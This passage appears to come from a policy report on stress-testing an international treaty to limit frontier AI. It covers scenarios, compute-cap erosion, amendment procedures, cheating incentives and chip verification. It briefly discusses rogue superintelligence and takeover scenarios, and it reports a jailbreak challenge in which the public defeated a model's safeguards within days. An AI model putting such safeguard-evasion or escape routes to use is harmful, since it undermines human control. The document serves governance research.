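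The protocol could itself produce a form of Hyperpower. In one version of that scenario, several governments jointly control a single superintelligence through an international organisation. The joint laboratory would become such an organisation if it built a superintelligence. The laboratory tier would stop a company or country from gaining this power alone, but would give it to the protocol's council. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that rival military powers inside such an organisation could restrain each other by threatening to retaliate against any takeover. One workshop participant, however, observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest actors controlled superintelligence.

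Only the ban helps against a Rogue ASI, and only if scientists recognise the danger before anyone trains the system and every country able to train it obeys. After training, it would probably be too late. The workshop report proposes emergency plans to isolate or destroy the data centre and, if necessary, shut down the internet, but none of the tiers provides for such plans.

In the last three futures, the tiers are useful only if they prevent the scenario. A treaty team should start those scenarios a year or two earlier, before superintelligence exists and while the council still has decisions to make.

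### Assumptions, vivid stories and age

People who build scenarios put their own assumptions into them. At the workshop, participants discussed one superintelligence under American control and another under Chinese control. Some expected the American system to solve major problems, though the group also feared nuclear war. Participants named no benefits of the Chinese system, and some called that scenario "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several regarded the United States as Canada's ally. A group in Beijing might well reverse these judgements, so a treaty team should ask people from each rival power to write their own scenarios.

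Agreement between scenario sets is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people often work on more than one of them. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Kokotajlo, for example, were among the outside experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations. People outside such a group may notice assumptions that its members share. One reader of Plan A, commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement, said the story assumes that political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028.

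Vivid details make a scenario feel more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability, even though its scenario was only one of the ways relations could break off.

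Plan A is a long chain of such events. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰). The Centre gave no probabilities for its scenarios, to keep attention on the decisions in each. But readers may then judge how likely a scenario is by how convincing it sounds. A drafting team can reduce this effect by writing all its scenarios at the same length and in the same plain style.

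Fast progress also makes scenarios out of date. In the Precarious Precipice scenario, AI agents in 2030 complete coding and engineering tasks that take a human expert several hours or days. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. The length of task they could complete at that rate had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, it would reach an eight-hour working day around the end of 2026 and four working days in early 2028. The scenario may assume a higher success rate, but it probably dates these abilities about two years too late.

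The AI Stall scenario also shifts. Cass-Beggs and da Mota meant it as the lower limit of what might happen, but their report sets that limit at roughly the level of 2025 AI in one place and 2026 AI in another. AI improved a good deal in between, so the mildest scenario in the set becomes less mild each time someone updates its starting point.

The Centre's Plateau scenario has aged worse, because it describes models in 2026 that still struggle with basic reasoning tasks. Even Plan A, which is only a few months old, may place its deal too late. The deal comes in 2029, but Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

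The Centre spent eight months building its scenarios. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would more than double in that time. Drafters can keep scenarios useful for longer by tying each one to a capability rather than a year. A scenario that begins when AI can do a month of a researcher's work unaided is equally useful whether that happens in 2027 or 2032. The team only has to keep checking how close AI is to that capability.

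## Testing measures on paper and revising them

A team can find many of a draft's faults on paper by testing it against a handful of scenarios. This takes a few people a few days, so it makes sense to do it before asking officials to spend time on an exercise.

### Going through the clauses

For each clause, the team writes down its purpose, the assumptions it depends on, a scenario in which they fail, a sign that they are failing, and a way to fix the clause. Identifying the assumptions takes the most thought. According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, a cap on training assumes that advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and that models below the cap stay harmless.

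| Clause | Purpose | Assumption | Scenario that breaks it | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prevent AI that people cannot control | Dangerous models need more computing than that | A new method cuts the computing needed a hundredfold | A model below the cap matches an older frontier model on tests of dangerous abilities | Lower the cap, and test abilities as well |
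| Registration of clusters above 16 H100s | Let inspectors find large training runs | Small clusters cannot train a large model together | Developers learn to train over ordinary internet connections | Heavy, steady data traffic between small sites | Limit the memory of unregistered clusters, or register smaller ones |
| Limits on research | Keep the cap effective | People do the research, and inspectors can interview them | AI systems do the research | A model invents a better training method unaided | Control what people use such models for |
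| Licences for developers and users | Keep risky models in responsible hands | Regulators can withdraw a model | A developer publishes the model's parameters | Unlicensed copies appear online | Require separate permission to publish |
| No condition for loosening the limits | Keep them while AI is dangerous | Nobody can control advanced AI | Researchers learn to control it, but one power vetoes any change | Experts from rival powers agree that the control methods work | Add a relaxation condition |

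Whether inspectors would detect a cheat needs a test of its own, so this table assumes that the parties comply.

A sign is useful only if somebody is looking for it and it appears early enough to act on. For the cap, a technical body could choose a reference model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Every three months it would record the smallest training run that had produced a model just as good at dangerous tasks. If that figure fell to 10²⁵ FLOP within a year and kept falling at the same pace, the parties would have about another year before a run at the cap could match the reference model on those tasks.

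The procedure resembles Assumption-Based Planning, which the US Army has used to find weak points in its long-term plans. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes its three parts. Signposts are warnings that a plan needs to change. Hedging actions reduce the damage if an assumption fails, and shaping actions make the failure less likely. In a treaty, the power to lower the cap is a hedging action, while limits on research are a shaping action because they are meant to keep efficient training methods from appearing. A draft that relies only on shaping actions has no way to reduce the damage when somebody publishes such a method.

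A team will usually find more faults than it has time to fix, and it should start with those whose consequences governments could not undo later. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse progress in algorithms or the release of a dangerous model. A government's refusal to admit inspectors is easier to reverse, since a later government can let them in. Some failures also make others worse. Efficient algorithms matter much more if many chips are missing from the register, because somebody could run the algorithms on those chips unobserved. After testing the clauses one at a time, the team should therefore test scenarios in which two assumptions fail at once.

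### Comparing measures by regret

Going through the clauses shows where each measure fails, but the team may still have to choose between several imperfect ones. Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for such choices called robust decision making. It is designed for "deep uncertainty", in which analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely each future is, or how much each outcome matters, all of which are in dispute for AI.

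Robust decision making looks for an option that performs reasonably well across many futures and for people with different values, whereas traditional decision analysis looks for the best option under one set of assumptions. In the full version, a computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios. People propose a strategy, the computer searches for futures in which it does badly, and people revise the strategy. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert 2019) presents this as a way to stress-test strategies without first making better predictions. The 2003 book tried the method on global sustainable development and found no fixed strategy that was robust, so it turned to strategies that change as new information arrives.

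The measure of performance is regret, an idea that Lempert and colleagues take from the statistician L. J. Savage:

regret = best achievable score in a scenario − the measure's score in that scenario

Suppose a team compares a training cap, tiered rules like those in CIGI's safety protocol, and transparency rules that only require companies to report what they are building. It scores each from 0 to 10 in three scenarios. The scores are fictional, and the regrets are in brackets.

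| Measure | Slow and controllable | Fast and controllable | Fast and uncontrollable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | 3 (6) | 7 (0) | 8 (0) | 6 |
| Tiered rules | 7 (2) | 7 (0) | 6 (2) | 2 |
| Transparency only | 9 (0) | 4 (3) | 1 (7) | 7 |

If AI advances slowly and people can control it, transparency scores highest, with 9 points. The cap scores 3 because it blocks a lot of useful AI, so its regret is 9 − 3 = 6. If AI advances fast and people can't control it, the cap scores highest, with 8 points, and transparency scores 1, for a regret of 8 − 1 = 7. The tiered rules are never more than 2 points behind the best measure, so their largest regret is the smallest of the three, although they don't outscore both of the others in any scenario.

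Now suppose that governments take years to set up the licensing bodies and apply the tiers late. The tiered rules then score 7, 5 and 1, and their largest regret rises to 7, so the cap wins because its largest regret is 6. The team would then stop refining the definitions of the tiers and ask how soon the licensing bodies could open. It could also work out how much delay would still leave the tiered rules ahead of the cap, which they are as long as they score more than 2 in the uncontrollable scenario.

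The calculation does not show that tiered rules are better than a cap in the real world, because it treats one point as equally valuable in every scenario. A low score in the slow scenario might mean a few years' delay in new medicines, while a low score in the uncontrollable one might mean the end of humanity. If a point in the uncontrollable scenario counts for more than three times as much as a point elsewhere, the tiers' regret there exceeds 6 and the cap does better, even with the tiers in place on time. People who fear extinction would think three far too low, and more careful scoring would not settle their disagreement with the rest of the team, because it is about values.

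Choosing the smallest maximum regret also has technical faults. Lempert and colleagues note that one unlikely but extreme scenario can decide the result, and that participants can manipulate it by misreporting what they believe. Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the ranking. Suppose somebody adds "do nothing" to the version with late tiers and scores it 10, 0 and 0. The cap's regret in the slow scenario rises from 6 to 7, so it loses its lead and ties with late tiers and transparency.

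A team can guard against this by fixing the list of measures before anyone scores them. Separate groups should then score the measures, including groups from the United States, China and countries without frontier AI. If the tiers rank first with every group, that is worth telling negotiators. If they rank first only with the American group, the team has found a disagreement that would come up in the negotiations anyway.

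### How quickly a compute cap weakens

For one assumption in the clause table, the team can use real data. Training methods keep improving, so a fixed number of operations produces better models every year. If efficiency doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months a fixed cap permits

2^(t/d)

times as much effective compute, meaning actual computing multiplied by the gain in efficiency. With *d* = 8, the cap permits 2^(36/8), or about 23 times as much, after three years. A developer who stayed exactly at 10²⁴ FLOP could then train a model that would have taken 2.3 × 10²⁵ at the start.

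The eight-month figure comes from an older estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis of 231 language models, which found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023 (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That analysis covered pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, but not the later stages that account for much of the recent improvement.

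Most newer estimates show faster progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* finds that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how much computing developers need to match a capability that somebody else has already reached, because progress of this kind undermines a cap. It finds gains of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review of the evidence by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of ten times a year for all stages of training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two and fifty.

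A tenfold yearly gain means that *d* is about 3.6 months.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | *d*, in months | Effective compute under a fixed cap after 36 months | Months until 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what 10²⁶ does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 8 times | 80 |
| 2.8 times | 8 | 23 times | 53 |
| 6 times | 4.6 | 216 times | 31 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 1,000 times | 24 |
| 50 times | 2.1 | 125,000 times | 14 |

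Lowering the cap as efficiency improves would keep dangerous training illegal, but people could eventually do that training on unregistered clusters. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the parties would have to reduce the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP after three years to keep effective compute constant. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered, can perform 10²¹ operations in about 17 hours. The parties would have to register ever smaller clusters, and Barnett expects the approach to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. Barnett therefore thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

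A cap may hold up better than this, though. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular innovations to see how much computing each one saved. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, but they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. In their reconstruction of the gains at large scales, 88 percent (measured in logarithms) came from two changes that help more as computing grows. These were the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

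If developers cannot use more computing, they also miss much of the benefit of such improvements. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this finding to MIRI's proposed cap. It estimates that with computing held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, compared with about every seven months when computing was growing. With *d* = 13, effective compute under a cap would grow only about sevenfold in three years. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than people had thought and that the case for banning research is weaker.

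Drafters should be careful with this more comforting number, because it applies to training runs a million times smaller than MIRI's cap and the rate differs with scale. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³. They also left out most gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks explain a large part of recent progress. Some of those gains come from distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. The repaired article on training does not prevent this. In one early case, the small model kept 97 percent of the larger one's capabilities and took 3 percent as much computing to train.

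The estimates for three years range from seven times to more than 100,000 times. No drafter can expect a number chosen today to be right in 2029, so the treaty needs a way to change it.

### Ways to change the rules

The simplest way is to put the number in an annex instead of the main articles. An article can require parties to obey the training limit "set in Annex 1", and the annex can also contain the method of counting and the list of permitted uses. States can then change the annex through a shorter procedure, without having to ratify an amendment each time.

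The parties also need fixed dates for review, and they can calculate how far apart these may be. If the cap is 1/*m* of the level that the drafters consider dangerous, the safety margin lasts *d* × log₂ *m* months. With a tenfold margin and *d* = 3.6, it lasts a year. Within that year, the parties have to notice the problem, agree on a new number and bring it into force. Reviews every five years, like those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would need a 100,000-fold margin.

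**The ozone procedure.** Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) contains the best-known procedure for adjusting limits. The steps are as follows:

1. Expert panels assess the science, the technology and the costs.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before they meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
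4. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notification.

Adjustments can change only the limits on substances that the protocol already covers. To add a new substance, the parties have to use the slower amendment procedure, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Governments adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The original protocol would only have halved the use of CFCs, but the adjusted text banned it in developed countries from 1996, except for essential uses. Adjustments can also loosen rules, as the 2018 one did by making exceptions for solvents in rocket engines and sprays for treating burns.

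An AI treaty could copy the division between adjusting and amending. The parties could lower the training cap by vote but would need an amendment to start regulating something new, such as how people use finished models. The requirement for two majorities would also suit an AI treaty. One could be a majority of the states with frontier developers and the other a majority of the rest.

The ozone timetable is too slow for AI, however. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), the parties adopted that year's change on 9 November, the UN notified them on 21 December, and it took effect on 21 June 2019. With the six months' notice before the meeting, the process takes more than 13 months. If training efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would grow about 13-fold in that time. If a problem also had to wait up to a year for the next review, it could last about 25 months, and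 the cap would need a margin of more than 100 times.

A faster alternative is to index the cap, as some governments index pensions to prices. Every three months the technical body would measure the smallest training run that matches the reference model, and the cap would change in the same proportion. States would agree to the formula once, and companies could roughly predict future limits. But companies might keep their most efficient methods secret, and the index would then fall too slowly. The formula would therefore need a minimum yearly reduction that applied unless the parties voted against it.

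**Emergency powers.** Some problems need a response in less than three months. MIRI's draft, for example, lets one official change a threshold for thirty days. Chatham House recommends that governments prepare national emergency AI powers that take effect automatically under predefined conditions. These powers would let authorities demand data quickly, restrict a system for a limited time and contact their counterparts abroad. Courts and public scrutiny would limit abuse.

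The same elements would work in a treaty clause. The trigger might be that two accredited laboratories independently find that a model below the cap gives amateurs serious help in making a pathogen. The technical body could then suspend the training and distribution of similar models for thirty days, after which the suspension would lapse unless the parties extended it. A vaguer trigger, such as "a grave risk to the public", would cover dangers nobody had foreseen, but a government could use it to hold back a rival's industry. Drafters could include both triggers and require a large majority to invoke the vague one.

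Emergency powers work well against a model that is still in one company's data centre, but they are much less useful once somebody has published an efficient training method, because people will still know the method after any suspension.

**Agreements for a crisis.** A crisis may also come before governments have any treaty, so Chatham House recommends keeping "off-the-shelf" agreements ready. States would settle the core in advance, including the main obligations, the wording and the general approach to compliance. The rest would be modules that they could select and adapt to the crisis. Existing bodies would handle as much enforcement as possible, since new ones take time to build.

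The repairs in the clause table are a good starting list of modules. If a method that cut training costs a hundredfold leaked onto the internet, governments could activate the modules that lower the cap and extend registration to smaller clusters, and leave the licence module for later.

The ozone agreements again provide the precedent. The United States had led the drafting of an amendment on HFCs, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, years before governments were ready to adopt it. When they were ready, in 2016, they could move relatively quickly because the text already existed. But Chatham House accepts that political will decides whether governments use such a text in a crisis.

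### When to loosen the limits

Most of these procedures help to tighten rules, but drafts have given little attention to how a treaty would loosen them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this problem for a cap on training compute. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some weaker AI powers have not, and that no member can switch off another's chips.

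Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons (START, New START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons), missile defence, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave early. The arms treaties usually let a party withdraw over "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many states still do not recognise that withdrawal. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice but no reason.

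An AI treaty therefore has to break new ground. Finke calls an agreed trigger for raising the cap a relaxation condition, expects the parties to raise it in several steps, and judges possible conditions by four criteria. In order of importance, these are:

- accuracy, or whether the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game it
- sovereignty, or how much freedom each state keeps to act on its own judgement
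- verifiability, or whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met
- precedent, or whether something similar has worked before

Finke puts accuracy first because the proposal assumes that governments willing to sign such a treaty would take the risk about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s and would also expect large benefits from safe AI.

| Candidate condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
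|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limits stay until all parties agree to end them | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
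| A new body defines the condition later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A period without incidents is an easy condition to check before lifting the limits, but it only shows that today's AI is fairly safe under them. Somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. A joint project would reduce the race between companies, but if the limits could be lifted only once certain states had joined, any of those states could keep the limits in force by staying out.

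Preparedness, the only candidate with a high score for accuracy, covers both safety research and society's ability to withstand the effects of AI, but it is hard to decide how much is enough. The parties could ask a council of experts whether the risk had fallen far enough, but governments might weigh the risks differently. The parties could instead give the council narrower problems, such as proving mathematically that a system will not produce harmful output, or explaining everything a model does in terms that people understand.

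A practical test could also be misleading. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded with all ten. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that raised its cap after the closed test would have done so too early.

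Since no candidate does well on everything, Finke combines several. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing its limits. These conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The approach follows the two steps of the ozone agreements, but because AI moves much faster, the limits would apply from the start and only the rules for loosening them would come later. The organisation would propose the conditions but could not impose them, since some governments will worry more about AI than others.

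A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously well behind, has just bought enough chips to train a model at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. Members need to be free to act before it catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice period should be no longer. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that other researchers had analysed. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

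A member could use the withdrawal clause to start racing, not just to defend itself against outsiders, and the countries that stayed would have only four months to respond. MIRI's draft protects them better because it requires a year's notice and the surrender of large chip clusters, but it would leave members exposed if an outsider caught up. Drafters could require four months' notice when the technical body confirms that an outside country is close to the cap, and a year's notice in all other cases.

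The five-year term has a similar problem. The agreement expires unless the parties agree to extend it, so a government that wants to end the limits only has to refuse. By contrast, the veto in MIRI's draft favours a government that wants to keep them. It might be fairer to extend the limits two years at a time, as long as a majority of either the states with frontier developers or the remaining states votes to do so.

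Companies would also prepare for the cap's expiry date. They could stockpile chips and better training methods, then use them all at once when the cap ended. Raising the cap in steps reduces this danger, but each step may have a larger effect than expected. If Forethought is right that many improvements work best at large scale, a cap ten times higher could permit more than ten times the effective compute, because methods that hardly helped before would start to matter. The parties should therefore test the models trained under each new cap before raising it again.

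### Flexibility and consent

A treaty that a technical body can change in a month may stay effective for longer, but signing it is a bigger commitment for states. A parliament that ratifies a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP has not agreed to lowering it to 10²¹. Companies that spend billions on a data centre want to know what they will be allowed to do with it in three years. A government that expects other countries to outvote it may decide not to join.

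The whaling convention deals with this by exempting any government that objects to a new rule in time. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling and still hunts whales. This kind of opt-out makes a treaty easier to join, but it would ruin a cap on AI training, because the countries most likely to object are the ones that train frontier models.

A better approach is to limit in advance how far the rules can change. States could agree when they ratify that the technical body may set the cap anywhere between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, that states can set it outside this range by a vote with both majorities, and that any new kind of rule needs an amendment. Each parliament would then know the strictest limit that officials could impose without a vote by governments.

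Flexible clauses can also hide disagreement. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices. An article under which a future body "shall determine" the cap may mean only that the negotiators could not agree on one. The team can expose this in a desk test by asking what the rule would be on the first day, before that body has met. If the draft gives no answer, it should include an interim cap.

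The procedure for changing a cap affects how low the cap must be set. If the cap needs to fall tenfold a year, a procedure that takes 13 months requires a starting cap 13 times lower than one that works immediately, just to cover the delay. Governments would therefore have to choose between approving every change themselves, with a much stricter cap from the start, and accepting a looser cap that others can tighten quickly.

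## Testing compliance and verification

The clause tests assumed that every party complied, but even a cap that the parties lower on time fails if one of them secretly ignores it. The drafting team therefore also has to ask whether a party would gain by cheating, and whether the others would find out in time to respond.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a government gains G if it breaks the treaty and nobody notices, and loses L if the others catch it, which happens with probability p. Complying is worth zero. On average, cheating is then worth

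(1 − p)G − pL

and complying pays at least as well when

p ≥ G/(G + L)

| Gain G | Loss L | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 100 | 20 | 83% |

Suppose a secret training run would, if undetected, give a government a few months' lead, worth 10 points. If the only penalty is a diplomatic protest, a loss of 5 points, the other parties have to catch two violations in three to deter it. If they would stop selling it AI chips, a loss of 20 points, catching one in three is enough. Drafters who cannot get more inspections can therefore ask for heavier penalties.

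If the government expects the run to bring lasting dominance, worth 100 points, the chip embargo will deter it only if the others would catch at least five in six violations. For a one-in-three detection rate to be enough again, the penalty would have to be 200 points. Few penalties are that large, which may be why MIRI's draft allows even military strikes.

The formula leaves out, among other things, the risk of falling behind by complying while a rival cheats. Suppose a government would lose 30 points this way and sees a one in three chance that its rival is already cheating. A secret programme of its own is then worth another 10 points as insurance, which raises its G from 10 to 20. With L at 20, the chance of detection needed rises from 33 to 50 percent. Mistrust can therefore lead governments to break a treaty that both would rather keep.

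False alarms are missing too. Suppose a monthly check raises a false alarm about an honest country 2 percent of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm over a year is then 22 percent. If the check detects 20 percent of real violations, and there is a 5 percent chance that a country is cheating, only about one alarm in three is genuine. Governments that know this may dismiss alarms, which would make the real penalty small however good the detection is.

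Domestic politics affects compliance because a defence ministry may hide a project from its own president, and a company may hide one from the state. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon use a game-theoretic model to study rivals that cannot directly observe each other's compliance. They conclude that a state that cannot see into its own AI industry cannot prove that it is complying. They want governments to treat domestic chip registries, licences and audits as part of their security policy. Restraint depends on whichever rival finds this openness more burdensome, so they suggest that the other rival might help it build the necessary oversight.

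### Finding out in time

Detection also has to come before the violator reaches the forbidden capability. If each monthly check has a 20 percent chance of finding a violation, the chance of finding it within *n* months is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

With a breakout time of six months, the chance of detecting cheating before breakout is about 74 percent. With three months, it is about 49 percent. If a state gains 10 from cheating undetected and loses 5 if caught, deterrence requires a 67 percent chance of detection, so the treaty deters cheating at six months but not at three. Better training methods could shorten the breakout time this much even if inspections stayed the same.

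Governments need time to respond as well. If they take two months to agree on what to do, only the first four of the six checks are useful, and the chance falls to 59 percent. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that finding a prohibited run after somebody has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that a miss in one month doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. Usually it does. If satellites miss an underground data centre in January, they will probably miss it in June for the same reason. In the extreme case, the checks always find one hiding place in five and never find the other four, so the chance of detection stays at 20 percent however many months they continue. For each method, the team should ask why it would miss a violation and whether that reason would still apply the next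 month.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a fuller model of a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret breakout that the rival doesn't answer is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. If one country catches the other cheating, it restarts its own programme and the race resumes. A cheater therefore gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if caught. With these values, the simple formula gives Gan's result that a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating.

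A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would require about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country in the example is willing to pay for. So a treaty can deter a government that calculates its interests this way and still give poor protection against one that doesn't.

The more useful finding is that monitoring becomes more expensive as the pause goes on. When the pause begins, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader in secret. Because both countries keep adding chips, that falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. With less time to respond, the parties have to pay for more monitoring to keep the same chance of detection, and after 18.9 months the cost exceeds what they gain from cooperating. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost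 half as much, but the countries would never agree to it if monitoring cost twice as much. They would also not agree if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, because it could then catch up in 4.4 months.

Gan chose most of these values for illustration, so month 18.9 isn't a reliable date for planning. The model also assumes that every alarm is true, and it includes the financial cost of monitoring but not the secrets that monitoring exposes. But the basic problem doesn't depend on the exact values. A treaty that pauses training but lets chip stocks grow becomes harder to verify every month, so drafters should also limit the number of chips or schedule more monitoring for later years.

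RAND finds that cheating also becomes harder to deter near the end of a race, because little time remains to punish violators once rivals believe that AGI is close. At that point, only consequences that last beyond AGI's arrival may still deter cheating, such as a rule that violators forfeit their share of the income from AI.

### The layers of verification

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, none of them foolproof, and recommends combining them so that one covers the gaps in another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how feasible many such methods are. "High" feasibility means that there are no major technical obstacles. "Medium" means that the method needs some innovation, but fewer than 200 experts could probably design and implement it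 within a year.

| Method | Feasibility | Time | How a determined state might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their locations | High | Under 1 year | Leave some chips out |
| Inspectors who count chips | High | Under 1 year | Keep undeclared chips elsewhere |
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year | Build underground, or use many small sites |
| Slow data links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | Find training methods that need less data traffic |
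| Chips that prove their location | High | 2–4 years | Extract a chip's secret key and fake its location |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years | Disguise extra work as repeated calculations |
| Secure processor sealed in with each chip | Medium | 2–5 years | Build in a secret weakness during production |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these estimates and call their assumptions very optimistic. They assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A "high" rating therefore means only that engineers know what to do if governments allow it.

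They also assume the opponent is a state with physical access to the chips that might spend billions of dollars on evading the rules. They aim to make a violation at least a hundred times harder, for example by making a secret training run take a hundred times as long.

**Declarations.** Each party declares its chips and data centres, and the others compare the declaration with sales records, customs data and factory output. This works well for new chips, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced.

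To test this layer, the team can work out how large a gap in a country's chip count would matter. A thousand H100s, each running at 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. A country with a million chips could therefore break the treaty with 0.1% of them, and it could easily attribute a gap that small to breakdowns and clerical errors.

Inspectors can check a site's declaration by looking for a random sample of the chips it lists. If an operator has secretly moved 1 percent of the chips, a sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one missing chip, and a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance. Cameras and guarded exits can then keep chips from leaving between visits.

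Inspectors also have to know what the chips are being used for, since a data centre used to answer users' questions looks much like one used to train a model. The two uses draw power differently, but an operator could disguise training by running it perhaps 20 percent slower. Scher and Thiergart think it more promising to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips with slow links between the groups. The links would carry text answers to users but not the heavy traffic of a large training run, though they might also block permitted services that produce images or video.

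An operator could instead declare its work in detail and let inspectors repeat small parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust. This leaves a loophole, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a job that needs 10²⁵ FLOP may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of permitted work could claim another 10²⁴ as repetition and use it for a forbidden run.

**Satellites and energy data.** Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as violations require less computing power, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail.

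| Hidden site | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual on a building this small | 28 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |

In one experiment, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Electricity records have limits too, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, and foreign inspectors need the utility's cooperation to see them.

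These results are for sites that nobody has tried to hide. A state could build underground, pump the heat into a lake or put the data centre inside a power station. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding hidden sites than public research suggests.

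Satellites suit a high limit much better than a low one. A site of 10,000 H100s would need about four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so analysts might find it before then. A team could test the analysts by mixing images of a few known small data centres with those of several hundred ordinary buildings and counting how many of the data centres they find.

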